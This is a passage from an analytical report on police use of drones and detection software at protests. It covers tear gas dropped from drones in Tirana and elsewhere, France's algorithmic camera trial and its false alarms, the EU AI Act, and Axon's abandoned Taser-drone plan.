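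A label on a circuit board can identify the supplier but not the operator. Stronger evidence came the next day, when Albania's Ombudsman, whose staff had monitored the protest, wrote to the Tirana police. MCN TV's *Plumba gome dhe gaz në protestë* (2026) reports that the letter lists tear gas dropped from drones among the kinds of force that the police must explain. Pressorg24's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026) reported that the police had not confirmed the use of drones by the evening of 29 November. Police drones therefore very likely dropped the gas, but there is no official account of how they did it.

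Gazeta Shqip cites reports from the scene that the drones operated without warning. In a letter, the Ombudsman asks the police for the time, place, order and warning for each use of rubber bullets, gas cartridges, drone-dropped gas and water cannon. The Ombudsman also asks who ordered force, what the rules say about minimum distance and permitted parts of the body, and how the public can identify officers. Until the police answer, nobody outside the force can say who chose where the gas would go, or whether anyone checked who was standing there.

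Counts of the injured rose over the weekend. Pressorg24 reported 61, and Heute's *72 Verletzte! Eskalation bei Protesten in Albanien* (2026) reported 72 across the weekend's two demonstrations. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026) reported that one protester was in critical condition. Six journalists were among those hurt on 28 November. The Ombudsman's staff met four protesters in hospital who said rubber bullets had hit them, one of them in the eye. Another said police had also shot him in the forehead with a gas cartridge from close range, which suggests a launcher on the ground. None of these reports attributes an injury to a canister from a drone.

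24 Orë's *Protestuesit zhvendosen drejt Bashkisë së Tiranës, policia ndërhyn me gaz lotsjellës* (2026) reports that protesters regrouped in the square and moved to the city hall, where some hit the windows with sticks and police again used gas and water. The second demonstration that weekend also turned violent. The gas may have angered people who had been peaceful, as the social identity account predicts. But masked groups had smashed windows early on, and some of them may have planned to go to the city hall anyway.

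The Ombudsman had already been investigating the police for months. JavaNews' *Protesta e dhunshme e studentëve në Tiranë, reagon Avokati i Popullit* (2026) reports an inquiry into the use of force at a student protest on 13 October, under the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights on the right to life, inhuman treatment and freedom of assembly. The Ombudsman plans to report to parliament in December and to publish the police's reply or disclose that they gave none. 24 Orë reports that the Freedom Party has asked parliament to set up its own commission of inquiry.

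The headline of Burimi (2026), *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë*, says Albania was the first country in Europe to fire crowd-control weapons from drones. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *New Frontiers* supports this up to January 2023, when the two organisations knew of such use only in Israel and Gaza. They added that many countries had bought the equipment, so another European force could have used it in the nearly four years after that without drawing much attention. The claim is plausible, and no earlier European case is well known, but it remains unproven.

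### Who made the five decisions

| | Sense and record | Label a threat | Choose the response | Aim | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2018 | Soldiers and drone cameras | Soldiers and commanders | Commanders | Operator positions the drone | Operator |
| Hebron, 2022 | Cameras, with image-recognition software | Soldier picks a person | Soldier | Software tracks the person the soldier picked | Soldier; software might set the exact moment |
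| Haryana, 2024 | Police and drone cameras | Police | Police commanders | Operator positions the drone | Operator |
| Tirana, 2026 | Police; drone footage if the police kept it | Not disclosed, presumably police | Not disclosed; the Ombudsman has asked | Presumably an operator | Presumably an operator |

The three drone deployments changed how the weapons were delivered but not how decisions were made. Hebron is the only case in which a machine reportedly took over part of one of the five decisions, which was aiming. Aiming looks like the most technical of the five, but the software still has to continually determine which figure on the screen is the person the soldier meant.

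Crowley's forecasts have held up fairly well, although the drones spread more slowly than their manufacturers hoped. In 2014, Desert Wolf wanted to build a thousand Skunk drones a month. Nine years later, INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights could name only Israel and Gaza as places where drones had dropped gas on crowds. Since then, police in two more countries have used drones to drop gas on crowds that included peaceful people, roughly as Crowley feared. In 2024, the international chemical weapons watchdog also found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench, and Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear gas grenades from drones. The turret's tracking software is a step toward the autonomy Crowley described, but a person still picks the target.

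### What distance changes

An operator two streets away has no reason to fire out of fear. The officer in Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône said he had a fraction of a second to decide, but a drone operator can watch for another minute, ask someone else to look at the screen, or bring the drone back. If frightened officers fire many of the worst shots, moving them away from the crowd should prevent some injuries, and it certainly protects the officers.

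Keeping officers safe also removes a reason to hold back. Officers who charge a crowd may get hurt, so a commander has to consider whether clearing the street is worth the risk. Sending a drone mainly uses up a canister and some battery power. Distance probably reduces the force that police use in panic and increases the force they use for convenience. Which effect is larger depends on the police force and its rules, and none of the four deployments has produced the figures needed to tell. It would be useful to compare the number of gas releases per hour of similar disorder with and without drones.

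The operator's safety should also change what counts as a justification. An operator who is not in danger cannot claim self-defence and has to point to a danger to somebody else. In the bottle scene, an officer in the police line could say that a bottle was coming at her head, but the drone operator would have to explain why releasing gas over several hundred people was the way to protect her. Police rules could require the operator to name the threatened person before releasing the gas.

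INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights worry most that no officer is present to judge in person what to use, how much, when and on whom. A camera replaces only part of this. Suppose a drone hovers at 50 metres and its camera covers an angle of 80 degrees. The picture takes in a strip of ground 84 metres wide. If it is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers a little over four centimetres, and a person's head is about four pixels wide. The operator can see that people are running but not whether they look angry or terrified. If the operator zooms in to see their faces, the picture no longer shows the side street where everyone is trying to get out.

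A drone can also show police that the exit behind a crowd is blocked, while an officer behind a shield may see only the first three rows. That is a good reason to fly a camera, but the drone does not need to carry gas to provide this view.

Ignoring air resistance, a canister dropped from 30 metres falls for about 2.5 seconds and lands at 24 metres per second, or nearly 90 kilometres an hour. People can walk into danger in that time, as they can with a delay-fuse grenade. An officer can point a launcher away from people's heads, but a falling canister tends to hit whatever is highest, which in a standing crowd means heads and shoulders. Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026) cites social media posts about Tirana that raised this danger.

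Desert Wolf planned to fit its grenades with parachutes, which soften the impact but make the grenades less accurate. At a descent of 5 metres per second, a grenade released at 30 metres takes six seconds to land, and a light wind of 3 metres per second carries it 18 metres sideways. Flying the drone lower reduces the drift but puts the drone within range of stones.

Drones also enlarge the area where police can use force. The stun grenade that France suspended has a range of 80 metres, while the Lucknow drones could fly a kilometre from their operator and so cover about 156 times as much ground, since area grows with the square of the distance. In Tirana, a drone with that range could attack people carrying firebombs outside one ministry or gas people singing in a square several streets away. Police who walk to a crowd usually pass other people on the way and learn something about them,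 whereas a drone operator may see only the place someone has marked on a map.

An operator can't talk with the crowd either. The speakers Desert Wolf fitted to the Skunk let an operator give a warning, but not hear someone shout that the exit is locked. Nobody can make a request to a drone at 50 metres the way an England fan in Lisbon could ask an officer to move the Croatians before a fight began.

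People who try to bring down a drone, as some did in Gaza and Haryana, are at least not attacking an officer. This may be the best practical argument for using drones, since damage to a machine matters much less than a serious injury to a person. But a commander should not treat every kite or slingshot as proof that the whole crowd is violent, because people who have just breathed gas may want to stop the next canister. A falling drone could also injure people in the crowd.

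Remote weapons could make it easier to hold police to account, since a drone or turret can record video and keep the kind of log that investigators in Mulhouse lacked. The Ombudsman has told the Tirana police to preserve radio traffic and footage from drones, body cameras and vehicles. But a force that wanted to avoid questions could keep no footage, so the weapon would have to be designed not to fire unless it is storing a recording.

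### Which policing model each deployment fits

Gaza fits escalated force most closely. The army tried to stop people from approaching the fence, did not negotiate a route or how much disruption it would allow, and shot thousands of them. Israel's government would object to the comparison because it regarded the demonstrations as cover for Hamas attacks during an armed conflict, not as protests for the police to manage. Some attacks did happen, but the gas fell on people in an area regardless of what each of them was doing, which is how escalated force treats a crowd.

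The turret in Hebron fits the strategic incapacitation model. It stands permanently at a checkpoint, combines surveillance with the means to disable people, and controls the place before a protest begins. Its tracking also suits the idea that police can pick out the few dangerous people in a crowd. The use of gas in al-Aroub, if residents describe it correctly, fits escalated force better. The same turret can be used in either way, so an army that buys a precise weapon may still use it imprecisely.

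Haryana's barricades, internet shutdowns and ban on gatherings are typical of strategic incapacitation. Ministers negotiated with the farmers' leaders, but mainly about crop prices. Negotiated management would have meant agreeing on how the march could reach Delhi. The police treated the journey itself as the threat. Drones let them use force on a crowd behind concrete blocks without opening the barrier or waiting for the farmers to reach it, much as ISPRA recommends in its brochure.

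In October, the Tirana police said they protected the right to protest and asked students to keep away from masked attackers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Police Urge Calm as Student Protests in Tirana Turn Tense* (2026). This stated policy separates peaceful protesters from violent ones, as facilitation does, although strategic incapacitation also sorts people. In practice, police also checked vehicles on the roads into the capital on 28 November, which fits strategic incapacitation better. Using gas on a mixed crowd without a warning would ignore the distinction between peaceful and violent protesters and come closer to escalated force.

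The orders the Ombudsman has requested could show which of these the police intended. An instruction to drop gas only beside people throwing firebombs would suggest that the police planned to target selectively but used a weapon that could not do so. If the instruction was to clear Skanderbeg Square by a certain time, the police had already decided to gas peaceful people there along with everyone else.

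## Software that reads crowds: France's camera experiment

In Gaza, Hebron and Haryana, people decided who counted as a threat. A French law of 19 May 2023 gave software a part in that decision by letting it monitor live security video and alert an operator to certain events. Parliament passed the law for the 2024 Olympic Games as an experiment that would end on 31 March 2025. It covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, so police could not use the software on protests. But the experiment tested the software on real crowds and produced an official list of what such software should detect.

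### What the software could flag

The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the official evaluation, gives the eight events that a government decree allowed the software to detect:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a closed or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
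- excessive crowd density
- the start of a fire

The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification and any link to other files of personal data. The events on the list also excluded analysis of people's gait, emotions or body temperature. The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, approved the arrangement in May 2023, partly because of these limits and because people would stay in control. (The law also allowed analysis of drone footage, but the government judged the technology too immature to try.)

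The software therefore did some of the sensing and suggested a first label, and people made every later decision. In the Paris metro, an operator looked at the video behind each alert and phoned the control room if it seemed serious, and the control room decided whether to send anyone. France's human rights advisory commission doubted that people would really be in control, because they tend to follow a computer's recommendation. The software named the type of event but did not mark on the picture what had triggered the alert. The national railway, SNCF, preferred this because its staff had to judge the image for themselves, while RATP, which runs the metro, would have liked the marking.

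### How well it worked

The evaluation committee included independent members, such as parliamentarians and academics, and representatives of the police and transport companies that used the software. It studied trials by the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics.

| Event | Alerts | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
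| Closed area | Metro, Olympics: 1,222 correct, 324 false | Shadows, reflections, people standing just outside the area |
| Wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics: 21, none false | At the Cannes marathon, the software had the directions reversed |
| Density | Paris police, Paralympics: 401, of which 42 false; metro, Olympics: 305 correct, 41 false | Miscounting tightly packed people |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics: 2, none false; metro, Olympics: none | Groups walking calmly in the same direction |
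| Abandoned object | Metro, Olympics: 42 correct, 151 false | Benches, buckets, puddles, people sitting still |
| Weapon | Tried only in Cannes, with many false alerts | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics: 7, of which 3 false | Headlights, lit signs, fountains at sunset |
| Fallen person | Paris police gave up on it before live use | Objects the size of a person; in Cannes, the pavement |

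Even correct alerts were seldom useful. In closed areas, the software often detected staff doing their jobs. At the Olympics, the metro's operators passed on only 14 of about 2,085 alerts to the control room: 11 for closed areas, two for objects and one for density. SNCF had 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Games, of which 168 were false, 81 were correct but concerned cleaning equipment, and 21 were worth checking. The Paris police judged 55 of their 431 alerts at the Paralympics useful enough for the command room to act on. However, the Comité d'évaluation found only one police intervention in the field that would not have happened without the software, and seven such interventions by SNCF across all its trials.

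The worst result came from the Cannes film festival in May 2024, where the software raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days. That is about two a minute, day and night, for the single officer on each shift. Officers reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. Cannes later chose cameras mounted lower and raised the thresholds, and its officers were much happier with the results. At the Christmas market, the software led police to a weapon, a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

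The committee judged the benefit "limited but real". The software helped most where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly. This was rarely the case during the Olympics, when police and volunteers were everywhere.

Nobody knows how many events the software missed, because the operators rarely watched the same video independently or staged incidents in front of the cameras. After overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked why there had been no alert and found that none of the cameras set to measure density could have captured it. The good results for density and crowd movement are also partly due to cautious settings. The metro set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that the software raised no such alerts during the Olympics.

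### Why rare violence means false alarms

Violence was not on the French list, but a system for protests would surely look for it. Even a very good detector would have trouble, because most of what happens at most protests is peaceful, so violence has a low base rate (the share of cases in which an event really occurs).

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the French trials. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 short video clips from protests, and 100 of them show violence. It catches 95% of the violent clips and wrongly flags 2% of the peaceful ones.

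| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent clips | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Peaceful clips | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or 4.5%, are correct. Yet the detector classifies 98% of all clips correctly, and a salesman could honestly say so. (A box that never raised an alert would score 99.9%.) In general, the probability that an alert is correct is

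P(violence | alert) = s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p))

where p is the base rate, s the share of violent clips the detector catches and f the share of peaceful clips it wrongly flags. With the same detector and a base rate of one in ten, 84% of alerts would be correct. A supplier who tests the software on a collection of riot videos will therefore see far better results than a police force that runs it on ordinary marches. At the original base rate, f would have to fall from 2% to below 0.1% before even half the alerts were correct.

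An operator can discard false alarms but has to look at 22 clips for every violent one, and after dismissing 21 in a row may also dismiss the next. If software released tear gas at each alert instead, it would gas about 21 peaceful scenes for every violent one.

Requiring a second detector to agree would help if the two made mistakes independently. The pair would then raise about 90 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 69% would be correct. But both detectors may well mistake the same outstretched arm for a gun.

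The metro's figures also show a problem that better detection cannot solve. Three quarters of its alerts were technically correct, but fewer than one in a hundred went to the control room. In the bottle scene, a perfect detector of thrown objects would also report a student tossing a water bottle to a friend.

### What the list leaves out

The list of eight events is a value specification because it determines which dangers the software reports to a commander. The decree was based on a risk analysis for the Games, which ranked lone attackers with guns, suspicious objects, intruders and dangerous crowding among the most serious threats. Those priorities make sense for a stadium, but at a protest some of the danger can come from the police, and no event on the list covers that.

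Suppose police close the street behind the 5,000 marchers. A blocked exit is not on the list, but the density alert might pick up its effects, since the transport companies found that the alert could reveal a broken ticket gate or an obstacle. The alert could come late, however, because operators often set a high threshold, such as more than ten people at over five per square metre. It would also report only "excessive density", not the police line causing it, so a commander relying on it alone might order people to leave by the street that police had closed.

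A frightened crowd would trigger the movement alert if people ran, but so would a crowd charging at the police. Frightened people with no room to run would not trigger any alert. Reading fear from faces would be hard to check and would require the kind of data that the French rules excluded. A record of whether police had fired gas a minute earlier would be more useful and less intrusive.

The software has no category for an officer's unlawful blow either. If the victim fell, the fallen-person alert might be triggered, but it was among the functions that worked worst. Some transport staff asked for software that detects fights, which the Comité d'évaluation considered a delicate matter because it would mean analysing behaviour. Such software might detect a baton blow, but not whether it was lawful, since that depends on what the person had been doing and what else the officer could have done.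 Attempts to reduce useless alerts might also remove police violence from the results. The closed-area alert kept flagging maintenance workers, and at one Olympic site it flagged two police patrols. An engineer could prevent such alerts by training the software to ignore uniforms, but in a fight detector the same change would exclude the officer's blow.

Omissions like these can also affect future software. The French rules required a log of every alert. A similar log from a protest would record people running, crowding together and entering closed areas, but not the baton charge that made them do so. Software trained on that log would repeat the error found in the football risk scores.

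Drawing the detection areas also involves a choice of values. The committee warned that placing one over just one stand in a stadium could single out younger or poorer spectators. At a protest, police could draw one around a "soft zone" like those at the Occupy camps.

A short list of events has advantages, however. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, noted that it helps to prevent discrimination. Each new category also means more analysis of the people on camera. But some of the gaps can be filled without more analysis of people. A camera can detect whether a gate is open, and police can log their own use of cordons, gas and baton charges.

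### Extensions and court rulings

Transport companies and local authorities had used such software before 2023 on uncertain legal ground, according to a review by the Sénat. The new law made the legal position clearer. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), states that local authorities may not use such software on street cameras unless a law allows it, even to catch people dumping rubbish.

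Parliament first tried to extend the experiment by amending a transport security bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the software, cites the Constitutional Council's ruling of 24 April 2025 that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the software was acceptable. The experiment had already expired on 31 March.

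Parliament then revived it until 2027 through a law for the 2030 Winter Games. In the summer of 2026, a broader public order law known as RIPOST extended it until 2030. The law's sponsor was interior minister Laurent Nuñez. When he was head of the Paris police, he sat on the evaluation committee and told members of parliament that he strongly favoured continuing the experiment. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) lists the measure as extending and widening the experiment. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the Constitutional Council approved almost the whole law.

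The law's wider scope matters more for protests than its new end date. The 2023 law allowed the software only for protecting events, with permits of at most a month. Now it may also watch the surroundings of buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. These permits last three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat lasts. As of September, the government had not published the list of places. If the finance ministry in the bottle scene were on it, cameras installed to protect the building could also be used to analyse the march outside. Some Paris police had already told the committee that the software might be useful in public order policing, for example when a march suddenly changes direction.

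There is also pressure to identify individuals. In October 2026, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) reported that Toulouse had tested a controversial program. The article quotes a statement that the technology was ready to spot a person from a photo as they passed a street camera, if the law ever allowed it in a terrorist or other extreme case.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, a European Union regulation of 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts conditions on others that it classes as high-risk. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One covers police use of live facial recognition and other real-time remote biometric identification in public places. It has exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a national law must permit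 the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. Another ban stops police from relying only on a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime. The ban on reading emotions applies only to workplaces and schools, so it does not cover software said to detect anger in a crowd.

Counting people or detecting movement without identifying anyone falls outside these bans. The Comité d'évaluation thought the French software was probably not high-risk either, because it seemed to improve the result of work that a person had already done. That reasoning is doubtful, since the software raised the alert before the operator looked. A better argument might be that the police uses that the Act classes as high-risk mostly involve judging people or evidence, whereas a density alert concerns a place.

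If the software counted as high-risk, its suppliers and users would have duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Act originally had these duties starting on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The EU AI Act has no rules on when police may use force or which weapons they may use. Its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and tools for judging whether someone will reoffend, but not weapons. Where its oversight rules apply, a person must be able to override or stop the system, but need not approve each use of force. A police drone that used only crowd density to choose where to drop tear gas would not break the ban on facial recognition and might not count as high-risk.

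## Police drones over crowds: trials, loudspeakers and the proposal to arm them

Most police drones carry a camera and no weapon. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, a research review, cites a count of 559 American municipal police departments that had acquired drones by 2020. The count may be too low, because departments also share drones or hire operators. According to Enemark's *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (2021), a camera over a crowd lets police estimate numbers, follow groups and spot overcrowding early enough to close a road. Some drones now also carry loudspeakers, and companies have repeatedly proposed adding weapons.

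### Drones that answer emergency calls

In a first-responder programme, police send a drone to an emergency before a patrol car arrives, or instead of one. Chula Vista, a city in California, began the best-known programme in 2018, and New York's police and several British forces have since tried such programmes. Typically, somebody phones the emergency number, a police pilot decides that the call deserves a flight, and a drone takes off from a rooftop dock. Software flies it to the address while the pilot points the camera and tells officers what it shows. The drone helps with sensing, but people still label the threat and choose the response. Enemark describes a Chula Vista case in which the drone filmed a man throwing away a gun and hiding a bag of heroin as he fled a police car.

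The police drone business is growing quickly. In November 2026 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, announced a $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reports that Axon will become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada.

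The main selling point is speed. A trial in Oceanside, California, halved response times for top-priority calls, and the police then added two drones, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Axon claims that agencies using Skydio's system have cut priority response times by as much as 65%, as Roebuck reports in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026). That figure is for the best agency, not the typical one. Response times also depend on whether the drone's arrival counts as the response. If it does, a drone that arrives in three minutes when officers take ten cuts the recorded time by 70%, but the officers who can bandage a wound or separate two fighters arrive no sooner. The research review found no systematic, independently validated evaluations of police drones, only reports from individual departments.

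None of these figures measures how a crowd behaves when a drone is overhead. A police force could find out by running the kind of trial suggested earlier for riot units, choosing at random which quiet marches to fly a drone over.

Response time would also be a poor objective at a protest, where officers have usually arrived before the marchers. Suppose 40 residents phone the police about the six bottle-throwers outside the finance ministry. A rule that sends a drone in response to every call would keep one above all 5,000 marchers for the afternoon. It would also let anyone who disliked the marchers' cause summon a drone by phoning the police.

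Some US states restrict police drones at protests by law. Illinois bars police from gathering information with drones, apart from listed exceptions. One exception covers special events such as parades, but the statute published by the Illinois General Assembly says this does not include any "political protest, march, demonstration" or other constitutionally protected assembly. Police may still send a drone to a 911 call to find victims or help with a health or safety need, so they could presumably fly one over a protest if someone reported an injured marcher. A guide from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly lists a ban on drone surveillance of people exercising their constitutional rights, unless the law specifically allows it.

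French police authorise aerial cameras for particular operations. For example, the Paris police headquarters issued a separate order for a single demonstration on 7 March (Préfecture de Police, 2026). In Lyon on 28 November, the authorities planned to use drones, helicopters and armoured vehicles. They banned undeclared demonstrations in part of the city but allowed a declared march opposing violence against women, according to Lyon Mag's *Lyon : manifestations interdites ce samedi* (2026). Sorting protesters by whether their demonstration was declared fits strategic incapacitation, although a drone looking for the banned protesters could easily film the declared march as well.

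### Drones that give orders

In late August 2026, a drone over a street in Istanbul's Fatih district flashed its siren lights and broadcast the message "This is a police drone, drinking alcohol in this area is prohibited," followed by an order to leave immediately. Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026) reports a similar broadcast on the Üsküdar waterfront, with a threat of legal action. These broadcasts were aimed at drinkers, but police could easily use the drones at a protest, since they said they had used the technology for about a year and in all 39 of the city's districts. The drones have thermal cameras and can follow a vehicle automatically. Officers presumably chose where to send them and what to broadcast.

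Paris police planned something similar for a large protest on 5 November. *Le Parisien* (2026), a summary of the French newspaper's report by the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, describes drones with loudspeakers that would tell people to leave the Place de la Nation after the march had officially ended. Police expected them to work better than loudspeakers on vehicles. The summary calls this the Paris police's first use of drones at protests, but given the camera order in March, it must mean drones with loudspeakers. Late on the evening of the protest, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the drones were telling demonstrators to leave. Russian state media have an interest in publicising French unrest, but the report matches the plan Le Parisien had described.

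Liaison officers in Sweden and Britain listen to protesters as well as talk to them, and can ask a commander to change the plan. A drone's loudspeaker only communicates one way, so if a marcher shouts back that the metro station is shut, the drone will just repeat its message.

The order can still be a useful warning. In Miami, people complained that police had fired without warning, and in a big crowd many people cannot hear a van's loudspeaker. In the open, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. With the same loudspeaker, a drone 30 metres overhead would therefore be about 14 decibels louder than a van 150 metres away, and no rows of people would muffle the sound. However, a van can carry a bigger loudspeaker, and people have to hear a drone's message over its rotors. An order such as "Leave by the north side, where the metro is open" would also help people more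 than "leave immediately".

Making warnings easier to give may also make force easier to use. If the rules require an audible order and five minutes to leave, an operator can comply by pressing a button, and a recording will prove it. But the rule does little to protect people whose exit is blocked or who don't speak French.

Someone also has to choose when the order begins. In Paris it was due to begin after the official end of the march. Under negotiated management, organisers would help set that end time and could phone to ask for another half hour. If a designer programmed the end time into a drone, everyone still in the square a minute later would count as disobedient, including people waiting for a friend.

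### Staying away, and filming the police

On 29 May 2020, four days after a police officer killed George Floyd, the American border agency flew a Predator over Minneapolis for about three hours. The Predator is a large drone best known for its military use, though this one carried only a camera. Enemark reports that 35 members of Congress objected that such surveillance could have a "chilling effect", in which people give up lawful activities because somebody may be watching.

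*An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones* cites the researcher Roger Clarke's claim that police drones would probably deter lawful political activity far more than crime. The claim is plausible, but it is a prediction. The nearest thing to evidence is the Ottawa police's view in 2002 that surveillance and heavy rain had kept turnout down.

The effect is hard to measure because people who stay at home do not appear in the footage. If news of a drone kept away 4% of the 5,000 people who would otherwise have joined a march, 200 people would be missing, too few to detect with a crowd estimate that could be off by 10%, or 500 people. It would be easier to invite randomly chosen people to the same march, mention the drone in half the invitations, and compare how many say they would go. Even if the average effect were small, it could be large among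 people with more to lose, such as immigrants without secure status.

Supporters of drones can reply that the camera also records the police. An overhead video of the second night in Albufeira, for instance, could have shown whether officers struck people who were standing still. A commander who knows a recording exists may think harder before ordering a charge.

The drawback is that the police own the recording. Reagan (2016) points out in *Police Plan to Use Tear Gas Drones* that bystanders have often helped victims of police violence get justice by filming it. Bystanders choose what to film and keep the file, whereas the police can point a drone's camera elsewhere or turn it off.

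Rules that protect protesters' privacy can make this worse. According to Capitol News Illinois, police in Illinois must delete drone recordings within 24 hours of a special event and within 30 days for most other uses, with exceptions for suspected crimes, ongoing investigations and training. If someone complained six weeks after an officer beat them, the police might already have lawfully deleted the evidence. An independent body could keep a sealed copy for a year and open it only after a complaint. Protesters would have to trust that body too, but it would have less reason than the police to try to identify them.

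### Axon's Taser drone

Police and manufacturers were discussing armed drones well before Axon's proposal. Reagan recounts that in 2012 a sheriff's official in Montgomery County, Texas, said the department was considering rubber bullets and tear gas for its drone. In 2014 the company Chaotic Moon used a drone to give a volunteer intern an electric shock. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had just killed five officers. According to Enemark, Taser International, as Axon was then called, received questions afterwards about putting its stun gun on a similar machine.

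By early 2022, Axon's AI Ethics Board had spent more than a year considering Project ION, a plan for a Taser drone. The board's 12 members advised the company but could not overrule it. They were asked to consider a small trial in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

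On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much bigger plan. Taser drones would be stationed in schools and other public places and linked to cameras that software monitored constantly. Fortune (2022) reported that a drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them.

Smith had sketched how this might work in a 2019 book, which The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) summarises. Software would detect gunshots, locate their source and, combined with a panic alarm, release a drone within a second. Software on the drone would look for muzzle flashes, and police would then fire the Taser remotely. The software would therefore suggest who the attacker is and start the response before a person took part. A person would still decide to fire, but Smith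 imagined the whole sequence taking two seconds, which would leave little time to check the software's suggestion.

Nine of the 12 board members resigned on 6 June. They objected that Axon had not consulted them about the new plan, that constant surveillance would harm people whom police already watched too closely, and that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Smith had told the Associated Press that the idea could save lives and needed public discussion, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). But he paused the programme. The trade magazine Government Fleet quoted him calling the drone "an idea, not a product".

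Axon later argued that police could have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, based on its own analysis of a Washington Post database. The company did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked. Because the database covers only fatal shootings, it can't be used to estimate how often officers would use a Taser drone where they would otherwise have used no force.

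In a January 2023 report, the former board members also warned that police might use force more often because people on a screen may seem less human and team decisions may leave each operator feeling less responsible. They wanted accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any use of force.

Axon replaced the board with an advisory council under one of its own executives. In 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads" but had no such product for sale. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In 2024 it bought Dedrone, which makes systems for detecting and countering drones, according to Critical Communications Review (2026). Axon already had Taser technology, and the Skydio deal gave it exclusive rights to sell one of the main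 American police drones. That doesn't prove that Axon plans to combine them, but it would have a drone readily available if it did.

Skydio has also changed its position on weapons. In mid-2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said it had been wrong to suggest that the company would stop the military from arming its drones. The digital rights group EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict its customers, including police, and that company policies currently do more than laws to keep police drones unarmed. Bry was answering a question about the military, so EFF's conclusion about Skydio's police customers is an inference.

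Mithril Defense, based in Texas, has gone further than Axon did. It is supplying at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado with drones that carry pepper gel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). A teacher raises the alarm with an app or panic button, and the company's pilots fly the drone remotely. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), the drone sounds a siren, the attacker is told to drop the gun and lie down, and the pilot uses pepper spray if they refuse. The drones can also ram someone at 60 miles per hour. The company has tested them in simulations but never against a real gunman. A security consultant warned that a pilot making a split-second decision might mistake a police officer for the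 attacker.

A school shooting is close to the strongest case for such a weapon, because the attacker is killing people and police would usually have to shoot them otherwise. But even in schools, the drones could be used for more than shootings. The company's chief executive said they wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife. At a protest, police would have to decide how serious a threat a thrown bottle is compared with those examples.

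### Could police use an armed drone ethically?

In his article, Christian Enemark tries to answer this for drones that an officer controls remotely. He wrote in 2021 that there were no reports of police using an armed drone violently, which is true only if one excludes the Israeli forces that used drones to drop tear gas at the Gaza fence in 2018. He concludes that police might be justified in using armed drones in a few emergencies, such as against a lone sniper, but that a plan to use them on crowds would be hard to defend.

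Enemark starts from the premise that police, unlike soldiers, must meet three conditions when they use force. Force must be necessary, the harm must be proportionate to the threat, and police must take precautions, which means planning to make force and injuries less likely. Few people would dispute this standard, though Enemark admits that police in many countries serve a ruling elite and do not follow it. Precaution is the most important of the three for policing crowds, because it applies when police choose their equipment, before anyone has become violent.

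The next premise, which favours drones, is that an officer who is out of danger cannot shoot out of fear and has time to see that a suspect is reaching for a phone and not a gun. Enemark cites Northern Ireland, where police used much less force after receiving long shields and fireproof overalls. The comparison is imperfect because an officer behind a shield still has to walk up to people, whereas a drone can make force more convenient as well as safer for the officer.

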